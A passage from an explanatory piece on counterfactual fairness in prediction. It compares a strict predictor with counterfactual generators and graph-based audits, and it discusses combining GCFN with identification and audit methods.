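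| Audit over graphs | Restrictions on arrows; linear equations; no hidden variables | A range of answers across graphs | A false restriction or equation gives a narrow range around a wrong answer |

Only the strict predictor guarantees counterfactual fairness without assumptions about equations, so a modeller who doesn't know the graph could reasonably start with it. If it is nearly as accurate as an ordinary predictor, as it was for the students' grades, there is little reason to generate counterfactual records. If it is much less accurate, most of the useful information is in the features that S influences. Using them fairly requires an assumption about how each person's features would have changed if S had been different, whether that assumption comes from a generator, a simulator or a list of models.

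These methods can also be combined. GCFN needs to know which features S may influence, and when nothing causes S, Zuo and colleagues' algorithm can identify them from the data. An auditor could then test the finished predictor with Valério and colleagues' procedure, which computes counterfactuals without GCFN's generator. If many predictions changed under these counterfactuals, either the generator or the audit's linear models would have to be wrong. If few changed, both methods might still share the same mistaken pairing of factual and counterfactual values.
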